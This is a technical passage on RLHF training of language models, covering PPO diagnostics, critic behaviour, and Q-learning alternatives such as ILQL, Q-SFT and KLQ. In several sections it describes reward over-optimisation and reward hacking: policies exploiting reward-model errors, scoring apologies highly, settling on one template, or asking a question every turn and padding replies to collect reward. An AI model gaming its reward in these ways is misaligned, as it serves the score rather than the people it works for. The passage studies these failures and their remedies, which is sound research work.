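where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Beyond $K \approx \ln M$, further optimisation mostly exploits errors. If $\ln M$ is the limit, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter.

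They tested the dependence on $M$ using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, while $\sqrt{M}$ explained only 80.3%. Plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for very slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for taking the square root of $\ln M$. The experiments used best-of-$N$ and a reweighting of sampled replies, not PPO. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-$N$ for the same gain, so $\ln M$ is not a usable KL target for a PPO run.

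An over-optimised policy is often obvious from its text. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with 1-billion-parameter models, the divergence reached about 50 and 85, and the policy wrote whole sentences without spaces between words. At their $\beta$ of 0.05, the penalty reduced the reward by about 2.5 and 4.3, yet these runs still had higher total rewards than the others. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, preferred the summaries from these runs to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The reward models of this size were also poor. They agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 77% for those with 6.9 billion parameters.

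Other over-optimised replies are more fluent. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The paper also reports clear differences between the policy's internal activations on eight over-optimised replies and eight normal ones. These differences might lead to an automatic warning, but 16 replies is a very small sample. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports models that settled on one high-scoring template regardless of the input.

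As *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues, the score and KL curves alone cannot reveal this failure, because they look the same whether or not the replies are improving. An independent evaluation has to run during training, not just at the end. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends fresh human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and checks of the reward model's calibration. If the judgements worsen, the quickest remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint.

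A more lasting remedy is to collect comparisons of the policy's current replies and retrain the reward model on them, an approach that also closed loopholes in the Atari experiments. Ziegler and colleagues compared a summarisation policy trained this way with one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's text. Both used 60,000 labels, and labellers preferred the first policy's summaries on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. Results varied considerably between runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

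### Clipped tokens and off-policy data

Before the first update, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the KL divergence should be 0. Before the first step on each batch, every probability ratio should be 1, so no token should be clipped. Any other value usually means that the program computed the two log-probabilities being compared under different conditions.

Dropout is one cause, because it randomly changes the probability of the same token on each pass. Huang and colleagues disabled it throughout for this reason.

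Temperature is another possible cause. Setting it below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.7, for example, the probability of "thing" after "Sure" rises from 0.60 to 0.64. A program that samples at 0.7 but computes log-probabilities at 1 therefore trains on data from a different policy. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this by building the temperature into the model.

Some clipping is normal on later steps. If the share of clipped tokens keeps rising, the policy is changing too much per batch, and the usual remedies are a lower learning rate or fewer passes. If the share stays near zero and the reward is flat, the steps may be too small. With only one gradient step per batch, the share is always zero, regardless of the step size. Some programs count every token whose ratio is outside the limits, while others count only the tokens whose gradient the clip removes.

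The software that generates text and the software that trains on it can assign different probabilities to the same tokens, which makes nominally on-policy data slightly off-policy. The share of clipped tokens can also fail to reveal this mismatch, because the ratios still start at 1 if the training software recomputes the old log-probabilities. Engineers have to log the difference between the two programs' log-probabilities directly.

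In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this for an agent that works in a Linux terminal, sometimes over more than 300 commands. T1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 122 billion parameters. Each layer uses only 8 of its 256 subnetworks, or experts, for a given token. A tiny numerical difference can change which experts the layer selects, so the update may change weights that weren't used to generate the text. Converting the agent's output to text and back can also split words into different tokens.

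Yang and colleagues trained on the exact tokens that the agent had sampled, and they recorded its choice of experts and reused it during training. With these corrections, the average absolute difference in log-probability fell from 0.021 to 0.013, or from about 2% to 1.3% of a token's probability. Some difference should remain, because generation ran one update behind training. Both averages are well inside a clip range of 20%, but a few tokens could still have very large errors. Yang and colleagues did not report how much the corrections alone improved the finished agent.

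The expert choices also affected the measured KL divergence, which was above zero even before training because the reference model selected its own experts. Yang and colleagues turned off the KL penalty to avoid penalising the policy for this difference.

### Entropy

Entropy normally falls as the policy concentrates on replies that score well. In the two-token example, the entropy of the first token is 0.69 when "Sure" and "No" are equally likely, 0.33 when one has probability 0.9, and 0.06 at 0.99.

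An early collapse is hard to reverse. If the policy wrongly settled on "No" with probability 0.99, it would write "Sure" about once in a hundred replies, and the average gradient towards "Sure" would be $0.24 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.0024$, one twenty-fifth of its value at equal probabilities. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model assigns most of its probability to a narrow set of safe but unhelpful replies.

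A stronger KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the more varied reference model. An entropy bonus also adds variety, but it rewards unlikely tokens even when they make no sense. Very high entropy therefore does not show that a run is going well, and a sudden rise may mean the policy has started to write gibberish.

### The critic's explained variance

*Explained variance* measures how much of the variation in returns the critic predicts:

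$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(G_t - V(s_t))}{\text{Var}(G_t)}$$

The critic's explained variance is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a critic that always gives the same value. Below 0, subtracting the critic's prediction adds noise to the advantages instead of removing it.

A good critic can have an explained variance well below 1. In the two-token example, a critic that predicts every state value exactly has an explained variance of only 0.05, because most of the variation in returns comes from tokens the model has not yet sampled. Explained variance is higher when the prompts differ greatly in difficulty, because the critic can then predict much of the return from the prompt.

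The critic's starting point makes a large difference. Huang and colleagues, like OpenAI, started the critic from the reward model. T1 had no learned reward model because its reward was the number of automated tests passed, divided by 20. Yang and colleagues therefore used *critic warm-up*, in which they ran training once over about 14,600 other tasks, kept only the critic, and gave it two batches to adjust before the main run. The critic's explained variance never went below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

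In an earlier run without warm-up, explained variance started at −33.6 and was negative for 30 of the 58 logged steps. The two runs also used different tasks, and the earlier one rewarded only complete success, so warm-up may not explain the whole difference.

A better critic does not guarantee a better policy. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues raised the critic's learning rate from 10 times the policy's to 20 times. The critic's explained variance improved from −39 to +0.11, but the reward stayed flat. They concluded that the tasks and tests were the problem, because a critic cannot provide information about partial progress if the reward does not measure it.

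Explained variance can also be high when the critic barely tracks how the state value changes within each reply. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this *value flattening* in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. They took 64 replies to maths problems from a 4-billion-parameter model, stopped each at 19 points, and generated 128 to 256 new continuations from every point. They used the share of correct continuations to estimate the true state value at each point. This estimate often changed sharply between neighbouring points, for instance where the reasoning went wrong, while the critic's prediction barely changed. During training, the critic got better at separating correct from incorrect replies, but its predictions varied less within each one.

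Li and colleagues suggest two causes. The first comes from the loss. With one final reward $R$ and $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, every token in a reply has the same target, and the critic's average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (V_t - R)^2 = (\bar{V} - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (V_t - \bar{V})^2$$

Here $\bar{V}$ is the average prediction over the reply's $T$ tokens. The second part penalises any variation within the reply, even where the true value changes. With unlimited data, the true values would still minimise the average loss, so this penalty can explain a tendency only when training is limited. The second cause is that neighbouring states share almost all their text, so they produce similar gradients, and training on every token repeats nearly the same update many times.

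The proposed remedy, SP³O, trains the critic at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each reply, with a fourth at 95% in long replies. Average accuracy on seven maths tests rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. With three randomly placed points, the smaller model reached only 36.6%, so the position of the points matters as well as their number.

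*Hista and Numca* found an even coarser critic. Its *State Value Estimation Benchmark* contains about 5,000 unfinished answers to 1,000 maths problems, and the value of each answer is estimated from 20 continuations. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy was frozen so that only the critic learned. On unseen problems, the critic's average error was 0.161, compared with 0.164 for predicting the average reward of other replies to the same problem. Training the critic on the test problems themselves reduced the error only to between 0.15 and 0.16, and its predictions stayed close to each problem's average reward.

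The measured errors overstate the critic's true errors because twenty continuations give a noisy reference. For a state with a true value of 0.5, even a perfect critic would show an average error of about 0.09. The result is also consistent with that of Li and colleagues, because a critic that tracked only problem difficulty could still separate many correct replies from incorrect ones in a mixed batch.

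A critic that predicts nearly the same value at every token in a reply does not bias the policy gradient at $\lambda = 1$, but it does not help identify which tokens improved the reply, the main reason to use a critic. Engineers can detect this problem by generating continuations from several points in a few replies and comparing their average rewards with the critic's predictions. If the critic predicts reward no better than the average for a group of replies to the same prompt, they may consider dropping it.

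### Reply length

PPO often makes replies longer, and longer replies can be better. Huang and colleagues' PPO summaries were longer than the supervised model's, but GPT-3.5 still preferred them when it compared summaries of similar relative length. Comparing at similar lengths also matters when an implementation choice makes replies shorter. Dividing the rewards in each minibatch by their standard deviation made summaries shorter and less popular, but that difference in popularity largely disappeared at equal lengths.

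Replies that keep growing until they reach the length limit may come from a bug in the supervised stage. Many programs pad short texts with the end-of-sequence token and exclude all padding from the loss, so the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token.

They also gave unfinished summaries a fixed reward of −1, which works only if finished summaries normally score higher. A larger reward model scored one of their supervised summaries at −3.4, so an unfinished summary would have received a higher reward.

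If the code is correct, the reward model may favour length. Penalising length does not fully solve this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction in methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. The correction did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Growth in length can also have a cause outside PPO. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, the average number of turns per task rose from 22 to 30. The agent was supposed to summarise its history when it ran out of context space, but 98.3% of its attempts at a full summary failed because of a badly chosen length setting. It therefore lost the record of its earlier steps and repeated them. A length penalty would not have fixed the setting.

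## Choosing between action values and policy gradients for a language model

On Atari, both DQN and A2C could learn from human comparisons, and neither was better on every game. For language models, however, researchers almost always use policy gradients, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The paper sorts the field by the categories of classical reinforcement learning and discusses only six methods that learn action values.

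### How the two families differ on text

| | Q-learning | Policy gradient with a critic, such as PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Output for each token | Expected return | Probability |
| Behaviour | Takes the highest value, with randomness added separately | Samples from its own probabilities |
| Training data | Can come from any policy | Fresh batches, reused briefly |
| Main source of error | Bias from the maximum and from bootstrapping | Noise in sampled returns |
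| What a pretrained model supplies | Useful internal layers, but outputs with the wrong meaning | A complete starting policy |

Always choosing the action with the highest value suits Pong better than conversation. In the two-token example, a greedy agent that has learned $Q^*$ writes "Sure thing" every time, even if the alternatives are worth only slightly less. One could instead sample tokens with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q}$, but the amount of randomness would then depend on the scale of the reward, just as predicted preferences do in the Bradley–Terry model.

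Q-learning is attractive mainly because it can learn from old data. This is especially useful when the data are conversations with people, which are slow and expensive to collect. It matters less when a reward model can score any number of new replies. Yang and colleagues point out in their survey that generating a reply only requires running the model, so fresh data are relatively easy to obtain.

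A single late reward also makes old data harder to use. A one-step target is valid whichever policy produced the data, but it carries the reward back only one token at a time. A target that sums the rewards over many tokens carries it back faster, but Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) note in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* that such a target is unbiased only if the current policy chose the tokens in between. A Q-learner trained on long replies must therefore learn slowly, use biased targets or collect fresh data.

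Policy gradients have the opposite weakness, since their estimates are noisy but can be right on average. With a language model, this noise is fairly easy to reduce by sampling many replies to the same prompt and averaging the estimates, although averaging does not remove bias.

### Is the vocabulary too large for Q-learning?

A common explanation for why policy gradients dominate is that a language model has too many actions. Yang and colleagues make this argument about soft actor-critic, the algorithm that PEBBLE used. They write that its existing variants for discrete actions assume small action spaces and do not scale to vocabularies of 32,000 to 150,000 tokens.

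Computation does not rule out Q-learning for a language model. Like DQN, the model already outputs one number per action in a single pass, and finding the largest of 100,000 numbers takes very little time compared with the billions of multiplications that produce them.

A harder problem is that a language model's raw outputs are log-probabilities, up to a constant, while a Q-network's outputs are estimates of return. Suppose the raw outputs for three tokens are 12, 9 and 3, and every possible return lies between 0 and 1. If the model writes the first token and earns a return of 1, Q-learning pulls that token's output from 12 towards 1. Once it falls below the second token's output, which is still near 9, the model ranks a token it has never tried above one that earned the highest possible return.

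Taking the maximum also tends to select overestimated values, and the resulting bias grows slowly with vocabulary size. For equally good actions with independent errors, the bias with 20,000 actions is about twice the bias with 18, so the size of the errors matters more than the number of tokens.

A large vocabulary rules out sampling in proportion to $e^{Q}$. If one token in 20,000 has a Q-value of 1 and the rest have 0, the model would choose the good token about once in 7,400 attempts. The sampling method has to exclude the thousands of tokens that make no sense in context, and a pretrained model's probabilities already do this.

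### *Sequence Tutor*: Q-learning on a pretrained sequence model

*Sequence Tutor*, by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, combined Q-learning with those probabilities. They first trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs to predict the next of 38 possible symbols. They then used its weights to initialise a Q-network, a target network and a frozen reference model. The reward for each note combined a score from hand-written rules of music theory with the note's log-probability under the reference model.

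They tried three versions of the method:

- Q-learning used this reward unchanged. Its best policy is deterministic, so the researchers sampled notes in proportion to $e^{Q}$ after training.
- Ψ-learning also subtracted the log-probability that the current policy gave to the note, which completes the KL penalty. It replaced the maximum in the target with a smoother function, the log-sum described below.
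- G-learning pursued the same objective, but its network left out the reference log-probability, which the program added back when it chose a note.

The researchers generated 100,000 melodies from each model and checked them against the rules:

| | Pretrained model | Q-learning | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repetitions | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
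| Melodic leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |

Listeners preferred the melodies from all three versions to those from the pretrained model. They liked Q-learning and Ψ-learning about equally, and both more than G-learning. The network needed the reference model to retain what it had learned from real songs. Training on the rules alone reduced the average log-probability of the chosen notes under the reference model to about that of random choice.

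This was an easy setting for Q-learning. There were only 38 actions, and many of the rules gave rewards during the melody. The discount was 0.5, so a reward ten notes ahead counted for about 0.1% of its value. Training used no human judgements; listeners only rated the finished melodies.

A second experiment, on molecules written as strings of characters, had weaker results. The share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but a measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42 because the model favoured simple, carbon-rich molecules. The researchers had added penalties to stop the model from exploiting the reward by repeating the letter "N" or producing long chains of carbon, because the reference model's probabilities had not been enough to prevent this.

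### *Way Off-Policy*: 20,000 actions and recorded conversations

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the method to open-ended conversation with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. They put more than 40 dialogue models online and recorded 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a model's response. They then trained new models on these recordings alone.

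The reward came mostly from how people reacted, measured by positive sentiment, long conversations, the number of words typed and laughter (each "ha" in a message). The model also earned reward for responses that closely matched the user's meaning and for asking questions.

Learning from a fixed set of recordings makes overestimation more dangerous. An Atari agent that overvalues an action tries it and finds out, but a model that learns only from recordings never gets the correction. Jaques and colleagues tried three remedies:

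- They ran the target network several times with dropout and used the lowest estimate.
- They drew candidate tokens from the pretrained model and let the Q-network pick the best of them.
- They added a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained model.

Ninety people then talked to the finished models and rated them on five seven-point scales, for a maximum total of 35:

| Method | Total rating |
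|---|---|
| Q-learning | 11.9 |
| Q-learning with dropout | 11.1 |
| Q-learning on candidates from the pretrained model | 10.6 |
| Q-learning with dropout and a KL penalty | 14.0 |
| Ψ-learning with dropout and a KL penalty | 14.7 |

The margins of error are between 1.6 and 1.8 points, so the difference between the last two rows means little. As a group, the models with a KL penalty were significantly better than the others. Without the penalty, the Q-learning model collected reward by asking a question in every turn and always writing the maximum 30 tokens, often with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". Drawing candidates from the pretrained model did not help, probably because the Q-network had drifted so far that its values for ordinary language were unrealistic.

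Jaques and colleagues add in a footnote that their models elicited more of the rewarded reactions than the pretrained model did, but did not get better quality ratings. They attribute this to the rewards, which covered only part of what makes a good conversation. The experiment shows that Q-learning can run on a full vocabulary and that a KL penalty keeps it from collapsing, but it is weak evidence that Q-learning improves a dialogue model.

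Ziegler and colleagues credit both papers for the KL constraint they use. Both papers maximise $\mathbb{E}[R]/c - D_{\text{KL}}$, which is equivalent to the RLHF objective, since multiplying it by $c$ gives the penalised reward with $\beta = c$. Ziegler and colleagues kept the penalty and replaced Q-learning with PPO.

### The log-sum and the best policy under a KL penalty

The KL penalty also connects the two families mathematically. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return after choosing token $a$, including the penalties on later tokens but not the one on $a$ itself. The best policy in state $s$ maximises

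$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This is the problem that Ziegler and colleagues solved for whole replies, with one token in place of a reply and $Q$ in place of the score. The solution has the same form:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}, \qquad V(s) = \beta \ln \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

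$V(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it is also the highest penalised return available from state $s$. It is called the *soft value*, and the sum inside a logarithm is the log-sum. *Soft Q-learning* uses it in the target in place of the maximum:

$$y = r + \gamma\, \beta \ln \sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a' \mid s')\, e^{Q(s',a')/\beta}$$

In the two-token example with $\beta = 0.5$, the last tokens' action values are their rewards, so

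$$V(\text{Sure}) = 0.5 \ln\big(0.6\, e^{1/0.5} + 0.4\, e^{0}\big) = 0.79$$
$$V(\text{No}) = 0.5 \ln\big(0.9\, e^{0.4/0.5} + 0.1\, e^{0}\big) = 0.37$$
$$V(\text{start}) = 0.5 \ln\big(0.5\, e^{0.79/0.5} + 0.5\, e^{0.37/0.5}\big) = 0.62$$

Each soft value lies between the average under the reference model and the maximum:

| State | Average | Soft value | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.48 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
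| After "Sure" | 0.60 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| After "No" | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The best policy begins with "Sure" with probability $0.5\, e^{(0.79 - 0.62)/0.5} = 0.70$, and then writes "thing" with probability 0.92. Over whole replies, its probabilities are:

| Reply | Reference model | Best policy at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Sure way | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| No way | 0.45 | 0.29 |
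| No thing | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The formula for whole replies gives the same numbers, because multiplying the token probabilities cancels the intermediate soft values and leaves $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(R - V(\text{start}))/\beta}$.

As $\beta$ shrinks, the soft value approaches the maximum. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017) uses this limit to show that ordinary Q-learning is the special case without a penalty. After "Sure", the soft value is 0.995 at $\beta = 0.01$. At $\beta = 10$ it is 0.61, close to the average of 0.60.

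The log-sum also reduces overestimation, because a token with a very low reference probability needs a very high estimate to affect it. Suppose every token is worth 0, but the network wrongly assigns 1 to a token with a reference probability of one in a million. The maximum is then 1, while the soft value is 0.002 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.31 at $\beta = 0.05$, so a weak penalty gives much less protection. Overestimating a token with a high reference probability still raises the soft value considerably.

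### When soft Q-learning is a policy gradient

Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives the action value in terms of the policy:

$$Q(s,a) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + V(s)$$

For "Sure", this is $0.5 \ln(0.70/0.5) + 0.62 = 0.79$, as it should be. Direct preference optimisation uses a similar rearrangement for whole replies to train a policy on comparisons without reinforcement learning.

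Schulman and colleagues put this expression into the squared-error loss of soft Q-learning. If $y$ is the target and $\alpha$ the step size, a gradient step changes the weights by

$$\alpha\,(y - Q)\,\big(\beta\, \nabla \ln \pi(a \mid s) + \nabla V(s)\big)$$

When the target exceeds the estimate, the first term makes the token more likely, as a policy gradient does, and the second raises the state value, as training a critic does. The step, averaged over tokens drawn from the current policy, equals a policy gradient step on the penalised return, scaled by $\beta$, plus a step on the critic's squared error.

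The equivalence holds only on average, so individual samples can differ. It also requires data from the current policy, which rules out a replay memory and allows only one step per batch. It fixes the relative weight of the critic's loss at $1/\beta$. With the usual entropy setting for Atari, $\beta = 0.01$, this weight is 100, whereas A2C normally uses 0.5. A weight of 100 made both methods unstable, so Schulman and colleagues rescaled the policy part of the Q-learning gradient. The resulting Q-learning agent learned much like A2C, without a target network or ε-greedy exploration.

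They also changed one line of a DQN program to use the log-sum. With an entropy bonus, it scored slightly higher than DQN, but with a KL penalty relative to random play, it scored lower. The two versions differ only by a constant added to every reward, so the whole improvement may come from an incentive to play longer games. They did only two runs per game.

### Implicit language Q-learning

*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) uses *implicit language Q-learning* (ILQL) to avoid taking a maximum over untried tokens. The network has new output layers for $Q$ and $V$, and the asymmetric loss for $V$ penalises estimates below the action values in the data more than estimates above them. Suppose the loss weights underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates. If the return after "Sure" is 1 in 60% of cases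 in the data and 0 in the other 40%, $V$ settles at 0.93. An ordinary squared error would give 0.60, and the maximum is 1.

A second loss lowers the values of tokens that don't appear in the data. During generation, the program reweights an ordinary fine-tuned model's probabilities by the exponential of the learned advantage. The resulting distribution has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty.

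Snell and colleagues tested ILQL on a game in which a model asks questions until a picture can be identified from the answers. It loses one point for each turn that this takes. Two harder versions also subtract points for questions that lead to yes-or-no answers, or to other uninformative ones. The table gives average scores, where higher is better:

| Method | Original game | Penalty for yes/no answers | Stricter penalty |
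|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| One round of value learning | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Supervised training on the best dialogues | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Supervised training on all dialogues | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

The recorded dialogues were already nearly optimal for the original game, so ILQL had little room to improve on them. It did much better than supervised training when the reward differed from what people had been trying to do. An adaptation of Ψ-learning scored only −10.05 with the yes/no penalty, barely better than supervised training on all the dialogues. Snell and colleagues used GPT-2 small and a simulated partner, so these results are weak evidence about large models or real users. ILQL also took about twice as long to train as supervised learning, and it needed three language-model-sized networks during training and two during generation.

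### Turning probabilities into action values

In *Q-SFT*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) criticise methods such as ILQL for adding output layers with random weights, which discards the pretrained model's knowledge of which tokens are likely. Their method keeps the original output layer and trains its probabilities to represent values. It uses the usual next-token prediction loss, but weights each token in the data by its estimated action value and spreads the remaining weight over the rest of the vocabulary. The method requires returns between 0 and 1.

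In the two-token example, half of the recorded replies begin with "Sure" and half with "No". The best continuation is worth 1 after "Sure" and 0.4 after "No". Training therefore gives "Sure" a probability of about $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ and "No" about $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, with the remaining 0.3 spread over other tokens. Dividing the probabilities of "Sure" and "No" by their original values of 0.5 recovers the action values, and the method does this division when it computes targets for earlier tokens.

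Hong and colleagues compared Q-SFT with supervised training and ILQL, mostly on a 345-million-parameter GPT-2:

| Task | Supervised | ILQL | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, average return | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Wordle, average return | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 |
| Twenty Questions, average return | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 |
| Household tasks, average success | 14% | 10% | 22% |

The household tasks used a larger model that can process images, and their figures are averages over six kinds of task. For chess and Wordle, all the methods started from random weights, so those results do not show whether Q-SFT makes better use of pretraining. A separate experiment on Twenty Questions tested this with a tenth of the data, and Q-SFT's advantage over ILQL was larger for bigger pretrained models. Hong and colleagues did not compare Q-SFT with PPO.

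### A direct comparison with PPO

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, using a method designed for RLHF that they call KLQ. It defines the action value as $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + V$, where the language model supplies $\pi$ and a new output layer supplies $V$. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every token has the same estimated value and the model writes exactly as before. This definition solves the problem that the language model's raw outputs are not returns.

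KLQ generates replies with the current policy, computes a target for each token and reduces the squared error between $Q$ and these targets. This also updates the policy, because the action value contains the policy's log-probability. The targets combine rewards over many steps, with weights controlled by $\lambda$ as in GAE, so that the final score reaches the early tokens.

Brown and colleagues prove that KLQ is equivalent to a version of PPO, in a specific sense. If each round minimises its loss exactly, KLQ produces the same sequence of policies and state values as a modified PPO that replaces the clip with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The strength of this penalty is

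$$\beta\, \frac{1 - \alpha}{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is now the fraction of the way that each target moves from the old estimate to the new return. The penalty equals $\beta$ at $\alpha = 0.5$ and disappears at $\alpha = 1$, the value in all of their experiments. In those runs, the exact solution would have had no protection against large changes in the policy, so the limited number of gradient steps must have supplied it. The result is therefore a link between the objectives more than an explanation of how standard PPO behaves.

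The experiments compared KLQ and PPO on summarising Reddit posts and replying to user messages, using models with about a billion parameters. Each run generated 75,000 replies and took about five hours on four GPUs. The two methods reached similar rewards in about the same time, even though the settings had been chosen for PPO. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, KLQ won more often than PPO at every penalty strength tested. However, each comparison used only 32 prompts, so a single win rate could be off by nearly 20 percentage points.

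Yang and colleagues' survey describes three more recent approaches. ShiQ uses multi-step targets, while TBRM computes a single error for the whole reply. Q♯ keeps the language model frozen and adds values from a separate network to the model's outputs during generation. The survey reports advantages in data efficiency and stability, but notes that value-based methods have appeared in only a few works and that their practical role is still an open question. It also calls for systematic comparisons across tasks and model sizes, because the choice between the families currently relies on rules of thumb.

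### Documented and later reasons for using PPO

The only technical argument in the early work is that policy gradients cope better with a changing reward, a problem that DQN agents later overcame. Ziegler and colleagues knew of the Q-learning alternative, because they cite it as the source of their penalty, but they do not explain why they chose PPO. The most likely reason is convenience.

Other researchers later gave most of the technical reasons for using policy gradients. Brown and colleagues point out that a policy gradient method can start directly from a pretrained model, while a Q-function needs a special construction. Hong and colleagues add that Q-learning has given disappointing results on large networks, which they attribute partly to unstable training on moving targets. Yang and colleagues mention late rewards, long replies and the ease of sampling.

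These are good reasons to prefer policy gradients, but they are not evidence of OpenAI's reasoning in 2019. The starting policy is the most convincing reason because it saves work in every run. Vocabulary size is the least convincing, since Q-learning had already run with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens before Ziegler and colleagues published. KLQ's results suggest that a well-initialised Q-function can match PPO on small models when both use fresh data and a KL penalty, but relying on fresh data gives up Q-learning's main advantage, the ability to reuse old data.

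## Deciding which parts of PPO to keep

PPO combines several components. A critic estimates the advantages, clipping limits each update, and the policy generates fresh replies to learn from. Researchers have since removed or replaced each of these while keeping the others, so anyone training a language model in 2026 can decide separately whether to use each one.

### Baselines from several replies to one prompt

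The critic supplies a baseline for the policy gradient. A language model can get a cheaper one by writing several replies to the same prompt and averaging their rewards. *Leave-one-out REINFORCE*, which Ahmadian and colleagues applied to RLHF in 2024, compares each of $K$ replies with the average of the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{S - R_i}{K-1}$$

Here $S$ is the sum of all $K$ rewards.

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) comes from a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning by Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek. It subtracts the average $\bar{R}$ of all $K$ rewards and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

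$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective. It spread widely in 2025, after DeepSeek used it to train the reasoning model R1.

Suppose four replies in the two-token example earn 1, 0, 0.4 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.45, so the first reply's advantage is 0.55 before the division. The other three average 0.27, so its leave-one-out advantage is 0.73. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *Le Critique* that the first value is always $(K-1)/K$ times the second, here 0.75, so choosing between them changes the size of the gradient but not its direction.

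Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because the divisor differs between prompts. Here it is 0.36, which turns 0.55 into 1.54. If the four rewards were 0.41, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.40, the first reply would get an advantage of 1.73, even though a gap of 0.01 between reward-model scores is probably noise. The problem is milder when answers are scored only as right or wrong. Wei and colleagues calculate that the standard deviation is at least 0.24 in any group of up to 16 replies that contains both right and wrong answers. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

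Dropping the critic removes one of the four networks in a PPO run and leaves only the policy to train, but every token in a reply then gets the same credit, as in the bandit view. This matters less if the alternative is a critic with value flattening, because its predictions hardly distinguish the tokens either. Training also has to wait for the slowest reply in each group, and a group in which all the rewards are equal gives the policy no learning signal.

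Training software agents can recover some of this credit without a critic, because a program can save and restore their working environment. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs one attempt at a task, returns to the steps where the policy was least certain, and tries several alternative actions from each. The leave-one-out baseline then compares attempts that share a history. In the two-token example, branching after "Sure" would compare "thing" with "way" directly, so the random choice of first token would not affect the comparison.

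On shopping, household and programming tasks, this method succeeded 3.6 to 6.1 percentage points more often than GRPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE with the same number of completed attempts. The proof that its advantage estimates are unbiased covers only the steps where the branches split. The method uses a heuristic to pass credit back to earlier steps, and because the advantages at a split average to zero, that credit carries little information about whether the earlier steps were good.

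### When a critic is worth its cost

Comparisons of PPO with GRPO had typically used a single batch size. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Within each task, both methods started from the same policy and maximised the same objective, so "PPO" here refers to estimating advantages with a critic and GAE, not to clipping.

Their analysis separates two properties of a gradient estimate. The *alignment* $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true one, and equals 1 when they point the same way. The *noise scale* $\nu$ measures how much individual estimates scatter. For a batch of $B$ replies, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is approximately

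$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

A larger batch reduces the noise but cannot raise the cosine above $c$. Suppose a critic lowers $\nu$ from 2,000 to 500, but its errors lower $c$ from 1 to 0.8. With 100 replies, the cosine is 0.33 with the critic and 0.22 without it. With 10,000 replies, it is 0.78 with the critic and 0.91 without it. The two cosines are equal at about 2,200 replies.

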